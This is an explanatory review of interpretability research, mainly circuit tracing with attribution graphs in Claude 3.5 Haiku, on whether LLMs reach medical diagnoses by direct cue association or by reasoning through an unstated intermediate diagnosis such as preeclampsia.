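# Pattern matching and multi-hop reasoning in LLM medical diagnosis: what interpretability studies show

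## What counts as pattern matching and what counts as multi-hop reasoning in a diagnosis

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using what it learned from a very large body of writing. Given a description of a patient, it can often supply a correct diagnosis or a sensible next question. Interpretability research tries to find out which computations inside the model lead from the description to the answer. Little of this research concerns medicine. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, separates a system's reasoning outcome (the conclusion it reaches) from its reasoning behaviour (the logic that leads to that conclusion), and finds that most studies examine only the outcome.

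*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, answered a question about a medical case. The patient is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which other symptom a clinician should ask about if they could choose only one, and it answered "visual disturbances". This is a good choice because her symptoms and test results suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can disturb vision.

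A model could produce the words "visual disturbances" in two ways. Medical writing often mentions visual disturbances close to descriptions of pregnant women with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, and a model could learn that link and use it directly, without representing any disease. Alternatively, the findings could activate an internal representation of preeclampsia, a word that does not appear in the prompt, and that representation could bring up the symptoms of the disease. The output would be the same in both cases, so reading it would not show which route the model took.

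### The test is dependence

A model is pattern matching when it goes directly from cues in the prompt to an answer it has learned to associate with them, without relying on an intermediate conclusion. It is doing multi-hop reasoning when it computes at least one intermediate conclusion from the prompt and its answer causally depends on that conclusion. In the example, the intermediate conclusion is the unstated diagnosis.

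In multi-hop reasoning, the answer depends on an intermediate diagnosis. A researcher could test this by replacing the model's internal representation of preeclampsia with one of gallbladder disease, without changing the prompt. If the answer changed to a symptom of gallbladder disease, it depended on the intermediate diagnosis. If the model still answered "visual disturbances", the answer probably did not depend on it.

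Finding a representation of preeclampsia inside the model therefore doesn't establish multi-hop reasoning. The model could represent the disease but still derive its answer directly from the cues, just as a person who reads the word "honeymoon" may think of weddings without using the thought. Similarly, the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats information read from a model's internal states as evidence only about timing, unless a successful causal experiment backs it up.

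Work on factual questions has a compact notation for these chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats a relation *r* as a function that takes one entity to another. A chain of *k* hops is then

e₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1,

where e₀ is the starting point, eₖ is the answer, and whatever lies between them is a "bridge entity". For the pregnant patient, e₀ is her presentation, e₁ is preeclampsia and e₂ is disturbed vision. The paper adds that it remains unclear whether models work through such a query hop by hop or encode the composed relation, r₁ ∘ r₀, as a single step. A model that had learned only the composed relation would go from presentation to symptom without computing e₁, and that is pattern matching.

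The notation fits medicine loosely. A phrase like "the capital of France" refers to one entity, but the findings in a patient's presentation support several diseases to different degrees, so r₀ returns something closer to a ranking than to a single entity.

Under these definitions, each hop in multi-hop reasoning may itself be a learned association, such as from findings to preeclampsia or from preeclampsia to visual symptoms. The hops form a chain only because the output of the first is the input to the second. Whether a case counts as multi-hop also depends on the question. If the prompt had asked for the diagnosis, preeclampsia would have been the answer, and a chain would have needed a different intermediate, such as a hypertensive disorder of pregnancy.

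An answer can be right or wrong under either label. A direct association gives the right answer whenever the patient resembles the cases it was learned from, while a chain that runs through the wrong disease leads to the wrong follow-up question, even if that question follows logically from the disease. The two can also operate together. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found evidence of both a two-step route through Texas and a "shortcut" from the prompt to Austin. For many answers, then, it makes sense to ask how much the answer depends on the intermediate step.

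### Physicians also diagnose by recognition

Doctors do a lot of pattern matching too, so it would be unfair to hold it against a machine alone. Dual-process theory, the dominant account of diagnosis in medicine, distinguishes fast, automatic, associative thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate, rule-based thinking (System 2). *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that System 1 sometimes produces highly accurate decisions from little information. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, cite studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in images with around 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, gastroenterologists were both faster and more accurate than second-year medical students. They diagnosed 77%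 of cases correctly, compared with 62% for the students, and took about 5.5 seconds rather than 8.2.

Recognition can also rely on irrelevant details. Schmidt and Mamede describe experiments in which resemblance to an earlier case influenced the diagnosis even when the shared detail was something like the patient's occupation.

Physicians also reason analytically. In studies from the 1970s, researchers watched doctors and students think aloud with simulated patients. Both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early on and then looked for information that would confirm or refute them. The difference was that the doctors had better hypotheses. Later studies found that physicians mix intuition and analysis in different degrees, depending on how complex or problematic a case seems.

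Misdiagnosis can come from missing knowledge as well as from hasty thinking. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* puts the share of misdiagnosed patients at 10–15% and gives "premature closure", settling on a diagnosis before processing enough information, as the most frequent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a more recent review, finds that cognitive biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that training aimed only at removing bias has produced inconsistent benefit. Schmidt and Mamede report that courses in how to reason had little or no effect whenever researchers measured trainees' actual diagnoses, while teaching about diseases looked much more promising. An LLM that gets a patient wrong may likewise have reasoned poorly, or it may just lack the relevant fact.

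Dual-process theory classifies thinking by speed, effort and awareness, whereas the definitions above classify computations by what the answer depends on. System 1 and System 2 therefore should not be equated with pattern matching and multi-hop reasoning. For example, an obstetrician who immediately recognises preeclampsia and therefore asks about vision has made two quick hops.

Expertise can also shorten a chain of reasoning. Schmidt and Mamede give the example of a patient with a heart-valve infection and sepsis. Students explained the case step by step, from the contaminated syringe to the symptoms, whereas experts used "sepsis" to stand for most of those steps. Training might do something similar to a language model. If so, a missing intermediate step would not be evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

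### Where an intermediate could sit in a transformer

The LLMs discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer typically has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) uses artificial neurons to process the information within each position. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

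In the preeclampsia example, attention has to combine the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the abdominal pain, which appear at different positions in the prompt. If the model reasons in two hops within a single pass, some layer must write a representation of preeclampsia into the residual stream, and a later layer must use it to promote words about vision. Pattern matching can promote those words without using a representation of preeclampsia.

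To find the handover, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Inspecting neurons one at a time does not work, because a single neuron usually performs many unrelated functions. Researchers may find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features. They can also train a transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP using sparse features. Because a transcoder reproduces the step from the MLP's input to its output, researchers can use it to follow influence from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to a particular output token.

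A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as whether the patient is pregnant, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its output. Steering is an intervention that adds or subtracts a concept's direction in the residual stream.

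Given how the two terms are defined, interventions are the strongest evidence, since they test dependence directly. Ameisen and colleagues require interventions even for their own graphs, because a network built to imitate a model may reach the same output through a different mechanism.

### Reasoning in one pass and reasoning on the page

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Once the model has written "this looks like preeclampsia," later passes can use those words along with the rest of the prompt, so the model no longer has to do both hops in one pass.

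A model does not necessarily use the words it writes to reach its answer. In the preeclampsia case, Claude 3.5 Haiku named visual disturbances first and mentioned preeclampsia only afterwards, in a rationale, so the rationale could not have influenced the answer. If the diagnosis played a part, it did so inside the model before the word appeared.

Rationales written before the answer are harder to judge. In *Diagnostic Reasoning Prompts Reveal the Potential for Large Language Model Interpretability* (2023), Savage, Nayak and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to diagnose exam cases using several styles of reasoning: ordinary step-by-step deduction, intuitive association, analysis of the underlying physiology, differential diagnosis (listing the candidate diseases and comparing them) and Bayesian updating of probabilities. On 497 questions, GPT-4's accuracy stayed between 72% and 78%, and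 no other style differed significantly from ordinary step-by-step deduction. Savage, Nayak and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can imitate physicians' reasoning and so give them a rationale to evaluate.

A model that writes five kinds of rationale with nearly equal success may be following five procedures, or following one and describing it in five ways. "Imitate" is the right word because we can't distinguish these possibilities from accuracy alone. GPT-3.5, the older model, scored 46% with ordinary deduction but 38% when it had to write a differential diagnosis, which suggests that the writing had some effect.

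Most of the direct evidence on how much a model can do without writing out its steps concerns general knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested separately whether the model internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall helped it use stored information about him. On average, they found substantial evidence for the first step and only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models were better at recalling the singer but not clearly better at using the information about him.

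A correct answer to such a prompt may still come from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. This suggests that models can do some two-hop reasoning within a forward pass, but that the ability is fragile.

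Newer models do better. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* describes tests in which models had to immediately answer questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Because these questions use real facts, they rule out memorized answers less strictly than questions about invented facts do, and they don't involve diagnosis. The results still make it reasonable to look for two-hop reasoning when a model gives a diagnosis in a single pass, but they don't justify assuming it is there.

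### Why the route might matter to a patient

The main clinical worry about direct associations is that they may fail for atypical patients. Preeclampsia, for example, can begin after delivery. A model that had linked pregnancy, high blood pressure and abdominal pain directly to a question about vision might not ask that question of a woman who gave birth four days ago. A model that first infers preeclampsia could still ask it, because any set of findings that suggests preeclampsia would lead to the same question.

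How physicians work offers some support for this. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* associates intuition with familiar situations and analysis with uncertain or unfamiliar ones. But that describes people, and the argument also has a gap, because the chain begins with an association too. If the step from findings to preeclampsia relies mostly on the word "pregnant", the chain will go wrong at the first hop for the same woman.

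The distinction also matters because a chain may be easier to check. A doctor who sees "preeclampsia" between the findings and the proposed question can dispute it or order a test for it, whereas a direct association has no intermediate step to dispute. This advantage exists only if the doctor can see the intermediate step and the answer depends on it. Showing a plausible diagnosis that had no influence on the answer could lead the doctor to trust the answer more than is justified.

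Both ideas are hypotheses. The one about atypical patients predicts that if researchers rewrite a case to remove the familiar cues but keep the same disease, accuracy should fall more for answers based on direct associations than for answers reached through the diagnosis. To test this, researchers must first establish which route a model took on a given case.

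## How an attribution graph separates a direct association from a chain of steps

Circuit tracing, the method that produces attribution graphs, is one of the most detailed ways to trace how a model reached an answer. Arrows in the graph show how much each active feature contributed to the next. A direct association appears as an arrow from the cues to the answer, while a chain of steps appears as arrows that pass through intermediate features. The arrows describe a stand-in for the model, so their reliability depends on how researchers build that stand-in.

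### Building a stand-in that researchers can read

The MLP is the main obstacle because its neurons apply a nonlinear function, so researchers cannot calculate one concept's contribution to another just by multiplying weights. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder is less suitable because it breaks down only what the model represents at one point, not the MLP's computation.

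Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

where E and D are matrices learned in training, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, and adds a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLPs did.

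A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so the replacement model can end up with a different answer. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on an 18-layer research model, using tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model chose the same token half the time. Because it so often gives a different answer, it can't be used on its own to explain the original model's answer.

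For each prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each token position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors it uses to normalise the residual stream. They hold both fixed in the replacement model, then add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position.

The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Researchers can see differences between the two models only by perturbing both and comparing the effects.

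Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors also makes the arrows easy to calculate. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so the arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its effective weight on the target. That weight adds up every route from s to t that does not pass through another feature, whether the signal stays at one token position or an attention head carries it to another. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows.

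### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a prompt activates a symptom feature at 1. The feature has a weight of 0.30 on the answer. It also has a weight of 0.8 on a diagnosis feature, which therefore becomes active at 0.8, and the diagnosis feature has a weight of 0.9 on the answer. None of these numbers comes from a real model. The answer receives

- directly from the symptom: 1 × 0.30 = 0.30
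- through the diagnosis: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- in total: 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02

The mediated share, the fraction of the answer's score that comes through the diagnosis, is 0.72 / 1.02, or about 71%. If the graph is accurate, silencing the diagnosis feature should lower the score from 1.02 to 0.30.

In a hypothetical second model, the symptom activates the diagnosis feature just as strongly, but that feature has a weight of zero on the answer, so the symptom alone supplies the 1.02.

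| Invented example | Diagnosis is an intermediate | Diagnosis is a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the diagnosis feature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score of the answer | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Score after silencing the symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Score after silencing the diagnosis | 0.30 | 1.02 |

Both models give the same answer with the same confidence, and a probe would find the diagnosis equally easily in each. Silencing the symptom doesn't distinguish them, because both routes start from it. The two models differ only in the last row.

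Even that row is easy to misread if one looks only at which word the model produces. The score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability by comparing it with the scores of all other tokens. If the only competing token had a score of 0, silencing the diagnosis would lower the answer's probability from about 73% to 57%. The model would still give the same answer, even though the answer's score had fallen by 71%. If the competing token had a score of 0.5, the same intervention would change the answer. An unchanged word is therefore weak evidence that an intermediate did nothing, and the change in probability is more informative.

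Real graphs also contain negative arrows, which make shares awkward. If the direct arrow in the example were −0.30, the total would be 0.42 and the diagnosis would account for 171% of it. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the signs and rescaling the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. With the rescaled arrows in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other node is

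B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the one-arrow paths, A² the two-arrow paths, and so on. In the invented example, the symptom's influence on the answer is 0.29 by the direct path and 0.71 by the path through the diagnosis. The price of this convenience is that B treats a feature that opposes the answer like one that supports it.

### From millions of arrows to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers use the influence scores to prune the graph, keeping the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then the most important arrows between them. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

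Many of those nodes have related meanings. A prompt about Texas may activate several features that respond to different subjects related to Texas, and the differences between them hardly matter for that prompt. Researchers combine such features into a supernode, usually by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

A node in an attribution graph counts as a hop only if it represents a new conclusion. Nodes that repeat the cue or prepare the model to output an answer it has already reached don't count, so a longer path does not necessarily contain more reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced it with an ordinary transcoder at each layer. One path had seven steps, but every feature on it was about Copenhagen, because the model was strengthening a single idea from layer to layer. Their cross-layer transcoder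 merged those steps into features at layer 1, which is one of the reasons they prefer it.

### Testing the graph in the original model

Before attribution graphs existed, researchers were already studying how models answer two-hop questions by intervening on their internal activity. A common technique is activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another, or from one layer to another, and observe the output. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that models tended to work out the bridge entity in early layers and begin the second hop only later. Copying a later layer's state back into an earlier layer corrected some of the models' wrong answers, which suggests that the second hop had started too late to finish. Patching tests the real model, but each test requires a separate run, and the researcher generally has to know what to look for. An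 attribution graph suggests which intermediate steps to test.

To test a graph, researchers change a group of features and compute the resulting MLP outputs once. They hold the original model's MLP outputs at those values up to a chosen layer, then let the model run normally from there. They also keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run.

This procedure confirms some arrows almost automatically. If a graph shows feature A directly exciting feature B, turning A down will nearly always turn B down, because the same fixed weights produce both the arrow and the experimental result. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the effects further downstream as the real test. In the invented example, silencing the symptom would lower the diagnosis almost automatically, so the more informative test is whether the answer then falls as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight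 to changes in the model's actual output, which are simple to interpret and free of these artefacts.

The researchers also rarely set a feature to zero. They often have to push it to a negative multiple of its original value before the output changes much, presumably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. In the invented example, setting the diagnosis to −2 times its value would take the answer's score to 0.30 − 1.44 = −1.14, compared with 0.30 when the diagnosis is absent. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they typically report the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature normally contributes. The direction of the effect and the pattern of which other features change are more reliable.

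The effects of suppressing features can distinguish parallel paths from a chain. The 18-layer model gave "basketball" a 65% probability as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph showed one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the features on the other path. If the two groups of features had formed a chain, suppressing the earlier group should also have reduced the later one.

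### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the clearest published demonstration of a two-step path, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%.

The attribution graph shows both the route through Texas and the shortcut. Features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activated a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital city. Together, these two groups raised the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through a group of "say Austin" features. The shortcut ran directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

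The researchers checked whether Claude itself worked this way by setting each of its main feature groups to −2 times the original value. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features switched off completely, while the "say a capital" features stayed close to their normal level. Without the information about which state was meant, the model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones: Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%.

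Inhibiting the features for "capital", by contrast, almost eliminated the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but left the Texas features largely active, and the likeliest next word became "Texas". Inhibiting the features for "state" did little, and the probability of "Austin" stayed at 91%.

Inhibiting the features for Texas, the intermediate step, reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98% to no more than 6%. The "say Austin" features dropped to about a fifth of their original activity, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. We would expect these results if the answer relied heavily on Texas.

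The remaining fifth can't be read as the shortcut's contribution, because the researchers pushed the Texas features far below zero, which worked against Austin as well as removing support for it. The results show that the answer depended on Texas and that a direct path also existed, but not how much each would have contributed in an undisturbed run.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model. The tracing used the model's own MLP neurons rather than transcoder features, which makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of the transcoder. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, has published replications and extensions of the attribution-graph method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations. The Python package *circuit-tracer* lets anyone compute these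 graphs and run interventions on models that have trained transcoders.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the intermediate step instead of suppressing it. They first gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which produced a similar graph with California in place of Texas and Sacramento as the answer. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they turned down the Texas features and turned on the California features they had found with Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%.

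They repeated the experiment with four other places, taking the replacement features each time from a similar prompt about a city in that place.

| Features put in place of Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength of the replacement | Model's answer to the Dallas prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
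| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Swapping features provides stronger evidence than suppressing them because a swap should produce one particular new answer. Suppressing a group of features can ruin an answer in many ways, such as by putting the model in a state so unusual that it can no longer handle the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features, the model stopped naming capitals altogether, and that kind of general damage could have contributed. But general damage would be unlikely to produce Sacramento, and even less likely to produce the correct capital for each of five different places.

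If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. The later layers evidently find the capital of whichever state is represented, so the second hop works as a general operation that the model can apply to other inputs.

In the invented example, suppose researchers replace the diagnosis feature with one for a different disease, which is also active at 0.8 and has a weight of 0.9 on a different follow-up question. If the model chooses its question through the diagnosis, the old question falls to 0.30 and the new one rises to 0.72, so the model asks the new one. If the model's disease features have no effect on which question it asks, it still asks the old one.

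However, a successful swap does not show how much the original answer relied on the intermediate. A strong enough California signal might override an answer that had come mostly from the shortcut. This is a greater concern for the swaps with places outside the United States, which required replacement features at eight times their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into a circuit handling American states. The Dallas case is convincing because silencing showed that the model needed Texas, and swapping showed that the later layers use the identity of the place.

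### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, which they call existence proofs, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often a model reasons in two steps. The other prompts may have involved chains that the tools failed to capture, direct associations, or something else.

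One reason a trace can fail is that it reaches an error node. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the trace ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not find what had triggered the model's refusal. If the transcoder had no feature for a diagnosis, that diagnosis could be hidden in an error node in the same way. Its influence on the answer would still be in the graph, but without a label or any connection to the symptoms.

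Attention causes a different problem. A graph traces the information that moves between token positions but doesn't show why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph for the model's answer, "B", led back to features on the text just after that option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That choice was made in the attention patterns, which the method had held fixed. In further experiments, the researchers found features that mark the correct option, but they could only conjecture about the rest of the mechanism.

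This is a serious limitation for medicine because many tests of medical models use multiple-choice exam questions. A model could infer a disease, use it to decide which option to attend to, and then copy that option's letter. Its graph would show little more than an arrow from the option to the answer, which looks like a direct association. Open questions such as "which other symptom would you ask about?" suit the method better.

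The graphs also show only active features. Diagnosis often involves ruling diseases out, and a disease the model has suppressed would be missing from the graph even if its absence decided the diagnosis. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they have to suspect beforehand that it matters.

The most troubling possibility is that the local replacement model works differently from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that an indirect path in a graph may not exist in the original. The available measurements are mixed. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, their responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 would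 mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. A long chain is therefore less trustworthy than a short one, and the best protection against a false chain is to intervene on the original model and check how its output changes.

The opposite error, in which a chain of steps looks like pattern matching, is harder to catch. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a small Boolean model whose true circuit was known, and found that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a multi-hop circuit into a sum of single hops while still reproducing the model's behaviour. The paper attributes this partly to widely used sparsity penalties.

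The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use suggests how this can happen. For each feature, the penalty depends on the length of a single vector that joins everything the feature writes to all layers. If a feature writes with equal strength to four layers, that vector is only √4 = 2 times as long as it would be for one. For small values, the penalty is roughly proportional to that length, so one early feature that writes to four layers is penalised about half as much as four separate features that each write to one. Training can therefore favour an early feature that supplies the later layers' output directly, even where the real model computes something in between.

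The evidence for this in real language models is still preliminary. The paper reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour, but no one can be sure which is right without knowing the true circuit. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case in the Copenhagen example, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

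Attribution graphs are therefore better at establishing a chain than at ruling one out. An intermediate that appears in the graph and also passes a swap test in the original model is good evidence of multi-hop reasoning on that prompt. A graph with only a direct arrow is much weaker evidence of pattern matching, because an error node, a frozen attention pattern or the transcoder itself could have hidden the intermediate. A claim that the model skipped the diagnosis needs further evidence, such as a graph from a per-layer transcoder that also lacks the intermediate, or an intervention on the diagnosis that leaves the answer unchanged.

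Each graph also covers a single output token. That is manageable when the answer is a city or a symptom, but many current models write long explanations before they give a diagnosis. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider full circuits for long written reasoning impractical to build at scale, so they trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence.

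## Four diagnostic questions traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues described four patients, including the pregnant woman with high blood pressure, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They named no disease in the descriptions and ended each one by asking the model for the single most useful thing to ask the patient. This kind of question suits circuit tracing because the model answers before it writes any reasoning.

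| Patient | What the model would ask about | Unstated diagnosis in the graph | Intervention reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 32, 30 weeks pregnant, with blood pressure of 162/98, severe pain in the upper right abdomen, mild headache, nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes | Visual disturbances | Preeclampsia | Yes |
| Woman of 35 with a severe headache that began at the gym, nausea and dizziness | Neck stiffness | Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) | No |
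| Woman of 24 with a severe headache, fever, confusion, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light | Rash | Meningitis | No |
| Man of 45 with a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness, and ankles that swell by evening | Chest pain | Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) | No |

### From preeclampsia to visual disturbances

The model's most likely answer for the first patient was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia. The graph contains many features related to the disease. Some respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to discussions of its symptoms, and some to any text about the condition. Lindsey and colleagues merged them all into one supernode.

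Features for the patient's findings activate this group, which in turn activates features for other signs of preeclampsia, including visual problems and proteinuria. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are also active. These disorders are plausible alternative diagnoses, since an inflamed gallbladder can also cause nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and abnormal liver tests.

The researchers then inhibited the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

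This is good evidence that the original answer depended on the preeclampsia features. A strong direct link from pregnancy and high blood pressure to visual disturbances might have preserved the answer without them, and language models often have such backups. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, cite work on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When researchers suppressed a component that normally copied a name into the answer, later components compensated. In the preeclampsia case, no backup was strong enough to keep "visual disturbances" in first place.

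The new answer is informative too, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce a question that suits the other diagnosis in the graph. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of inhibiting them, so they did not choose the gallbladder label to fit the result.

Even so, the evidence is weaker than in the Dallas case, where replacing Texas with California made the model answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues do not report swapping preeclampsia for another disease. Decreased appetite is also much less specific than Sacramento, since it accompanies many illnesses and often goes with nausea, which the prompt mentions. The model could have gone straight from nausea and abdominal pain to decreased appetite without using the gallbladder features.

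Researchers could check this by inhibiting both sets of diagnosis features. If the model still produced a question about appetite, that question probably did not depend on the gallbladder features. Replacing preeclampsia with gallbladder disease would test the original path better, especially if the model then produced a more specific question, such as one about pain after fatty meals.

The grouping of features is also a problem, because the preeclampsia supernode includes features that respond to discussions of the disease's symptoms, which include disturbed vision. Inhibiting the whole group could therefore have weakened associations between symptoms as well as the representation of the disease. Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several representations with slightly different contents. Inhibiting only the features that respond to the disease's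 name would better test whether the diagnosis itself mattered.

### How the findings add up to preeclampsia

The pregnancy features were by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The headache, abdominal pain and liver results contributed less.

A feature's inputs add up and have to pass a threshold, so the first hop resembles a clinical score in which each finding adds some points. Suppose that pregnancy is worth 5 points, high blood pressure 3, abdominal pain 1, and the headache and liver results half a point each, and that the preeclampsia features need at least 6 points. These numbers are invented to show how such a score could go wrong.

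| Invented patient | Points | Preeclampsia features |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, with all the findings | 5 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 10 | Active |
| Pregnant, with high blood pressure and no other findings | 5 + 3 = 8 | Active |
| Gave birth four days ago, with all the other findings | 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 | Inactive |

The second woman may simply have had high blood pressure since before her pregnancy. The third may well have preeclampsia, but the model would miss it if its pregnancy features stayed inactive after a birth.

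So the step from findings to preeclampsia may itself be weighted cue matching, even though the path as a whole counts as multi-hop reasoning.

But the unequal weights don't prove that the model reasons badly. An obstetrician would also give pregnancy and high blood pressure a lot of weight, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after it, and high blood pressure is its central sign. The method represents the input to every feature as a sum, so it doesn't mean much that the graph represents the diagnosis that way.

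Researchers cannot tell from a single prompt whether the model relies too heavily on pregnancy. They would have to change one finding at a time and measure the preeclampsia features. For example, if the pregnant woman had normal blood pressure, we would expect those features to weaken relative to the gallbladder features. If they hardly changed, the model would be giving too little weight to the rest of the case.

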